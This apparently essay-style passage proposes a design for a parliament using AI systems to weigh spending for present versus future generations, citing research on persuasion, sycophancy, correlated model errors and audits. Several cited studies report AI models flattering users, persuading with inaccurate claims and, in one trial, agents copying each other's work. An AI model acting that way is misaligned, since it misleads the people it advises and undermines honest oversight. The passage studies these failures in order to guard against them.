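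Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* proposes starting with a short step. The country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, which it might manage alone without losing its lead. Its leaders, with better AI advice than they have now, could then extend the pause by another month, and later for longer. Alternatively, the country could invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. The delegates might adopt a temporary constitution for a year while they kept working.

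This resembles the Montreal Protocol, where governments could accept a modest first step because they would soon review it. But the ozone controls stayed in force until governments changed them, whereas a pause ends unless somebody extends it. Each extension also uses up some of the leading country's advantage, so a country six months ahead could not safely pause for a year by itself. As Forethought points out, leaders who secure ten years in power can use them to secure another twenty, and a government that decides when the reflection ends would have the same opportunity.

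*Viatopia and Buy-In* presents a more hopeful view of public support. It argues that most people are satisfied once they have met their main needs, so humanity could drift naturally into deeper reflection in a world of abundance with safeguards against catastrophe. Contented people may well be willing to wait, but they might not reflect. A few ambitious people would also be enough to break the pause.

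Some critics think a long reflection would be undesirable even if it were possible. If advanced AI could cure diseases, people would die of them while the reflection went on. Defenders can answer that only irreversible steps need to wait, and medical research could continue. That answer is weaker if the cures depend on the same AI systems that make the irreversible steps possible.

Another view is that humanity doesn't need a special period of reflection. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, suggested that competitive markets with suitable taxes might lead to a good future without anyone planning it. Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is compatible with billions of people living in poverty. Simon agreed that redistribution would also be needed. How much to redistribute is itself a question about values, which people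 would still have to answer if they relied on markets.

### Where the comparison with science breaks down

The ozone assessments described the atmosphere, and scientists could check them against measurements. Conclusions about values have no such check. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. On one theory, totalism, the best future is the one with the most welfare in total. On another, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level c. If wᵢ is the welfare of person i, the value of a population is

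V = Σᵢ (wᵢ − c),

and totalism is the case where c = 0. The two futures in the table are invented.

| Invented futures | People | Welfare of each | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 100 billion | 10 | 1,000 billion | −1,000 billion |
| Smaller | 10 billion | 50 | 500 billion | 300 billion |

Totalists prefer the crowded future, while people who set the critical level, c, at 20 think it would be worse than having nobody at all. They can agree on every fact about both futures, and no measurement could show which value of c is right.

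People can check some of the reasoning behind a conclusion. It may rest on a factual mistake, contradict something else its supporters believe, or change when somebody rewords the question. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. These checks can expose poor arguments, but two careful people could pass all of them and still disagree. If people defer to an AI system because it keeps being right about facts, as Torges expects, they may also trust it about values, where it has no such record.

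Assessments have also improved because people complained about them, as when developing countries objected that the early IPCC had too few of their scientists. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that much moral progress came from excluded groups who organised on their own behalf. People who will live two centuries from now cannot object or organise, and digital minds might not, because their developers could train them to approve of their situation. Climate reports also affect future generations, but the absence of those generations does not make a temperature projection less accurate. Their absence might, however, lead to a wrong conclusion about what they are owed.

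Those who own the AI also have a stake in the answer. The ozone panels relied on engineers from companies that used the chemicals, but a rival firm could test a claimed substitute in its own plant. If an AI company ran a global consultation about AI, it would own the systems used to ask the questions and summarise the answers, as well as the product under discussion. Landemore accepts that a draft from a single model would come from an interested party, and that using several models would still leave control with a few labs. IAI News' *We need to democratize AI* concludes from a governance failure at OpenAI that holding companies accountable should not be left to boards they appoint themselves. A stake does not prove bias, but outsiders checking for bias on a question of values have no correct answer to compare the results with.

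In one way, disagreements about values are easier to deal with than disagreements about facts. If two laboratories measure different amounts of chlorine, averaging their figures does not make the result correct. People with different values can sometimes strike a bargain that gives each side most of what it wants, as in the trade between the environmentalists and the utilitarians. Governments could adopt such a bargain without deciding who was right, though it would protect only those with someone to bargain for them.

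## A process designed to be believed, accepted and answered

Many proposals for AI-assisted reflection concern all of humanity, but a single parliament with money to divide would be a more manageable place to start. Suppose a country saves its mining revenue in a national fund and spends 10 billion crowns from it each year. Parliament wants to use AI to help decide how much should go to present needs, such as hospitals, and how much to reducing risks, such as pandemics, to later generations. It also wants a conclusion that people will believe, accept and act on.

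Norway has come close to this without AI. In 2025, an assembly of 56 citizens chosen by lottery considered how the country should use its oil fund, worth about 21 trillion kroner by the end of that year. Future Assembly's *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025) lists the 19 recommendations that more than 75 per cent of members supported. One was to set aside part of the fund for investments in developing countries, even at lower returns. The seven civil society organisations behind the assembly promised to reply in writing within a month and to review the results after a year.

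Pope (2025) notes in *Norway's citizens want to share their fortune with future generations and the world* that the government had no role in the assembly and promised nothing. Norway's Ministry of Finance wrote in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that the fund is "not a policy tool" for aims other than long-term saving. The report's executive summary does not mention the assembly. The ministry wants politicians to set priorities through the yearly budget, so the imaginary parliament would do better to ask about spending than about the fund's investments.

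| Stage | Somebody has tried | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Governments and parliaments give assemblies a question | Government and opposition must both approve the wording |
| Choosing AI systems | Public bodies use AI to summarise comments | A separate buyer, several developers and firm inspection rights |
| Evidence and values | Separate experts brief an assembly | Results for every combination of estimates and values |
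| Deliberation | Assemblies on long-term questions, and AI mediation in experiments | Both together, with a real decision at stake |
| Checking | Researchers repeat analyses with many AI agents | The same checks on a public inquiry about values |
| Response | Ministers must answer climate advice | Ministers must answer a conclusion reached with AI |
| Reopening | Treaty members review ozone controls on a schedule | A flaw in an AI model triggers an early review |

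### The question and the systems

A parliamentary committee would write the question, and members from both the government and the opposition would have to approve it. This guards against a loaded question, a known risk for climate assemblies. The committee would also name the decision the answer should inform, such as the budget two years ahead. Otherwise the work could repeat the problem with America's acid rain programme, where little of the research answered Congress's questions.

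Parliament's research service would choose the AI systems and pay for them from its own budget. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how such purchases tend to go wrong. Public bodies have few technical staff, so they write loose specifications, sign contracts they cannot enforce and routinely give up the right to inspect how a system makes decisions. Weinberg gives no figures for how common this is. Even a careful buyer has little basis for choosing between AI tools for public deliberation, because there is no established certification for them.

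The research service could buy from at least three developers and refuse any contract without inspection rights. One model should have downloadable weights, so that critics can rerun the analysis even if a company withdraws its model. These rules guard against the suspicion that the funder chose the answer. Rival governments jointly sponsored the 1985 ozone review, which protected it from that suspicion. The UN's AI panel has faced the same suspicion because of its donors.

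### Keeping evidence and values apart

Norway's assembly had a separate group of six experts who chose speakers and supervised the briefing papers. An inquiry that uses AI needs a sharper division, because a model can mix facts and values in one fluent answer. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the share of the money that goes to later generations. If each extra crown does less good than the one before, the total benefit might be

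√(1 − s) + w × a × √s.

Here a is how much good a sum does for later generations compared with the same sum spent now, and experts can estimate it. The weight w is how much a later person's welfare counts compared with a living person's, and citizens have to choose it. The benefit is greatest when

s = (wa)² ÷ (1 + (wa)²).

| Best share for later generations (invented model) | Equally effective (a = 1) | Twice as effective (a = 2) |
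|---|---|---|
| Later people count equally (w = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| They count half as much (w = 0.5) | 20% | 50% |
| They count a quarter as much (w = 0.25) | 6% | 20% |

Only the product of w, the weight on later people, and a, the estimate of effectiveness, affects the result. An expert who wanted more money for the future could double a and get the same result as doubling w. Europe's critical loads for acid rain show the risk, because they hid political choices in the science. To prevent this, the experts would publish their estimate, with its range, before the citizens discuss the weight. Publishing the whole table would also let two people who want different shares see whether they disagree about facts or values.

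*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots, whose answers depend on hidden choices about how to frame a question, what to assume and what to value. It proposes varying those choices and showing how the answer changes. It is less clear which choices to vary in an open-ended question than in a data analysis, where a statistician can list them fairly easily. Parliament's table would probably need more than two dimensions, and someone would have to decide how many to include.

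### The citizens' part

A lottery would choose about 100 citizens. The European Commission held a similar panel on fairness between generations in autumn 2025, with three sessions of three days each, according to *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*. In Norway, 10 of the original 66 members dropped out after the first session, held online, and nobody left after the second, held in person. This is only weak evidence that meeting in person first would reduce dropouts, because most of those who left cited work or health. Norway's organisers also gave extra places to people aged 16 to 24, to stand in for children.

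The Norwegian assembly used no AI, according to the case record *The Norwegian Future Panel* (arild.ohren, 2026). In the imaginary inquiry, AI would translate, explain the evidence and draft statements for the group. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should support people's judgement in this way and not replace it. Members would write down their own view before consulting the AI, so that anyone could later see how far their view had changed and why. This would guard against the over-reliance seen in the British experiments on moral advice.

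Weinberg warns that AI summaries tend to leave out uncommon views and make a group sound more united than it is. To address this, Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system categorised their words so they can object.

A few members of parliament and finance officials should also attend, as politicians did in Ireland's convention on marriage. In a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a reader with experience of scenario planning argued that the main benefit often comes from getting the relevant people to think about the future together. Officials who only receive a finished report would miss this.

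### Persuasion and accuracy

The citizens will hear arguments from AI systems, and these may be persuasive without being accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds. The most effective strategy, supplying many facts and apparent facts, was 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month later, more than a third of one model's persuasive effect remained.

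In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, though the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. When the researchers told a standard model to use only accurate information, its effect when promoting conspiracies fell by about two thirds, while its effect when refuting them hardly changed. Conversations that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

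Parliament should therefore require accuracy and pay for fact-checking. This will help with claims about pandemics, but not with the weight on later people.

People are also poor at noticing a bad adviser unless somebody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser over several conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the other 48 per cent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

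An inquiry about later generations offers no such feedback. Organisers could let members practise using the AI systems on questions with known answers, to see how each one goes wrong. But if a system answers factual questions well, members could also come to trust it on values without good reason.

### Flattery and slant

AI systems also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgements of people's posts with the models' replies to those people. When replying, models that had partly agreed with a post often agreed fully or took no position, but models that had disagreed rarely switched to agreement.

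Sycophancy may do less harm than many people expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, some after talking to an AI system. The system gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. A model instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no trend towards greater sycophancy among 102 other models.

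That result is reassuring about polarisation, but people would also move closer together if a system pulled everybody towards its own slant. The conversations made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of the pull came from useful information. But Enríquez and colleagues cite studies which found that language models lean towards Western cultural values, and a bias about how much later generations count would matter even more here. Before the assembly meets, auditors could ask every model about this many times in different wordings and publish the spread of answers. This would reveal a slant that varies between models, but not one they all share.

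### What agreement between models proves

An obvious check is to repeat the analysis with models from different developers and see whether they agree. How much their agreement proves depends on how often they make the same mistakes. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

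n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18. However many similar models a parliament added, the figure could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together. Numerical estimates can be even more alike. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

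Some of the shared errors behind Kohli's figure may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier research which found that errors become more correlated as models improve.

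Gorbett and colleagues also show that accuracy can matter more than variety. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1 per cent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers found within model families by one method, both would accept 4.2 per cent. With 0.26, their average across families, both would accept 3.3 per cent. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the higher correlation would reduce the share both accept to 2 per cent. Parliament should still use models from several developers, partly because outsiders will trust the result more, but this will protect against error less than it might expect.

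A vote among models can hide a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which the majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, though with 15 models some of that is luck. The inquiry should therefore publish minority answers as well as the majority answer, and have people examine them.

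Another easy check is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite on separate occasions. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. Gorbett and colleagues found that this catches some shared errors but misses models that are consistently wrong.

### Repeating the analysis in the open

Models that make the same mistakes on questions with one correct answer can still disagree about an analysis that can be done in several ways. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets by AI agents. Agents with the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions. Agents encouraged to find support for the hypothesis supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses, but the instructions still affected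 the results of the analyses it approved.

Whoever writes the instructions can therefore strongly influence the answer. The inquiry would have to publish every prompt and the full record of every run, including those it discarded. Otherwise a ministry could repeat the analysis until it got the result it wanted.

AI reviewers would not settle such disagreements either. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same financial data. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of their estimates. The spread shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated them. In trial runs, some agents had found and copied each other's work. The inquiry's teams should therefore work separately and publish their results before they see anyone else's.

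Gao and Xiao then gave separate agents the jobs of listing the possible methods, ruling out invalid ones, running the rest and checking the work. They applied this process to ten published studies and found that some conclusions held under every valid method and others under none. Each reanalysis took hours and cost tens of dollars, which any parliament could afford. For the national fund, this process would test the estimate of how effective the spending is, but not the weight citizens choose.

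### Opponents and auditors

Before the final vote, opponents of the draft conclusion would get the same AI systems and budget as its supporters, to look for the strongest argument against it. This guards against one-sided briefing. The closest precedent is the RAINS model, which suspicious negotiators could rerun with their own targets. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's choices came closer together when the AI gave more opposing arguments, though this is only a correlation. Opponents can also use AI to produce persuasive but false arguments, so both sides need the same fact-checking.

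The national audit office, which had no part in choosing the systems, would then inspect the records. It would need both AI and human specialists. In Gao and Xiao's project, AI cross-examination found the substantive errors before human reviewers did, but an AI auditor may miss the same errors as the systems it checks. An outside audit guards against mistakes that everyone involved has overlooked. It can also lead to better procedures, as the review of the IPCC did after the Himalayan glacier error.

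The public may not accept a conclusion even if it passes all these checks. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people accept authority when they recognise who made the rules, can follow the reasons and can get a credible review. Putting Parliament's name on the question would help people recognise who made the rules. The inquiry would also give its reasons in plain language, and anyone who thought it had made a mistake could ask the audit office for a review.

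### Who must answer, and what that is worth

The finance minister would have six months to publicly accept, change or reject each recommendation, with reasons, and parliament would then vote. This guards against the report being praised but never answered. The British climate law shows that a legal duty to respond can at least produce detailed replies. Each accepted recommendation would also need a department and a budget line, because American cities mostly dropped letters that had worked if sending them wasn't already someone's job.

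A hypothetical calculation shows when such a duty is worth more than a better analysis. For the government to carry out a sound conclusion, the inquiry must reach one, and the government must then consider, adopt and execute it. The chance that all four steps happen is the product of four probabilities.

| Invented probabilities | Starting point | Extra accuracy | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
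| Conclusion is sound | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Government considers it | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Adopts it, if considered | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Carries it out, if adopted | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sound conclusion carried out | 7.2% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Mistaken conclusion carried out | 1.8% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

The duty to respond adds far more good decisions than extra accuracy does. Without that duty, even a perfect inquiry would raise the share of good decisions to only 9 per cent, because the conclusion was already likely to be sound and the government was as likely as not to ignore it.

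But the duty to respond also nearly doubles the chance of acting on a mistake. If a mistake does as much harm as a sound decision does good, the duty still helps more than extra accuracy. If a mistake does more than about 1.7 times as much harm, extra accuracy helps more. If it does more than four times as much, the original process already does more harm than good on average, and the duty makes it worse.

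The calculation assumes that the duty changes only whether ministers consider the conclusion. If they began routinely rejecting recommendations and adoption fell below about 16 per cent, the gain would disappear. The calculation also assumes that ministers are as likely to adopt a mistaken conclusion as a sound one, and that making an inquiry more accurate does not make it more convincing. For a conclusion about values, "sound" can only mean that the conclusion would survive further scrutiny.

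### Limiting the damage from mistakes

People who rely too much on AI advice may agree on a mistake, and a process designed to get conclusions acted on would then help put that mistake into practice. Dissent reports are the easiest protection to provide. Three members of Norway's assembly signed two minority opinions, and the organisers also published six proposals with between 50 and 75 per cent support. The minority opinions asked for additions and did not challenge the main recommendations, so they were only a mild test of this protection. In the imaginary inquiry, a researcher would help dissenters, and the minister would have to answer them too.

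Parliament could also commit money in stages. Suppose the assembly recommends spending 3 billion crowns a year on later generations, and parliament starts with 600 million a year until a review after three years. It would then spend 1.8 billion crowns before the review instead of 9 billion. The 7.2 billion difference is money saved from misspending if the recommendation is mistaken, but money kept from a better use if it is sound. With an 80 per cent chance that it is sound, starting small is better only if a misspent crown does more than four times as much harm as a well-spent one does good. This assumes that reviewers learn as much from a small programme as from a large one, and that parliament could stop either equally easily. In practice, a large programme has more employees and contractors to defend it, which strengthens the case for starting small.

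It is harder to say which choice is reversible. Waiting is not automatically the safe option, because parliament can spend saved money later but cannot give back years of treatment to patients who went without, or undo a pandemic that better preparation would have prevented. For each recommendation, the assembly could state how long it would take to undo and who would be worse off in the meantime. Parliament could require a larger majority for anything it could not undo within a few years.

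### When to reopen the conclusion

A full review every five years would guard against an outdated conclusion, as scheduled reassessment did for the ozone treaty. In January 2026 an expert council proposed five-year reviews of the Norwegian oil fund's investment strategy. The ministry has asked the council to begin a review, but will consider some of its other recommendations later. The imaginary parliament should hold its review early in some cases, for example if someone discovers a serious flaw in one of the AI models, or if new evidence puts the effectiveness of the spending outside the experts' published range.

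The current division of the money would stay in force until parliament votes again. If it lapsed automatically, opponents could win by delaying the review, as in the dispute over the IPCC's timetable. The audit office, rather than the government, should decide when an early review is justified, because AI analyses are cheap and a new government could order one after another until it got the answer it wanted.
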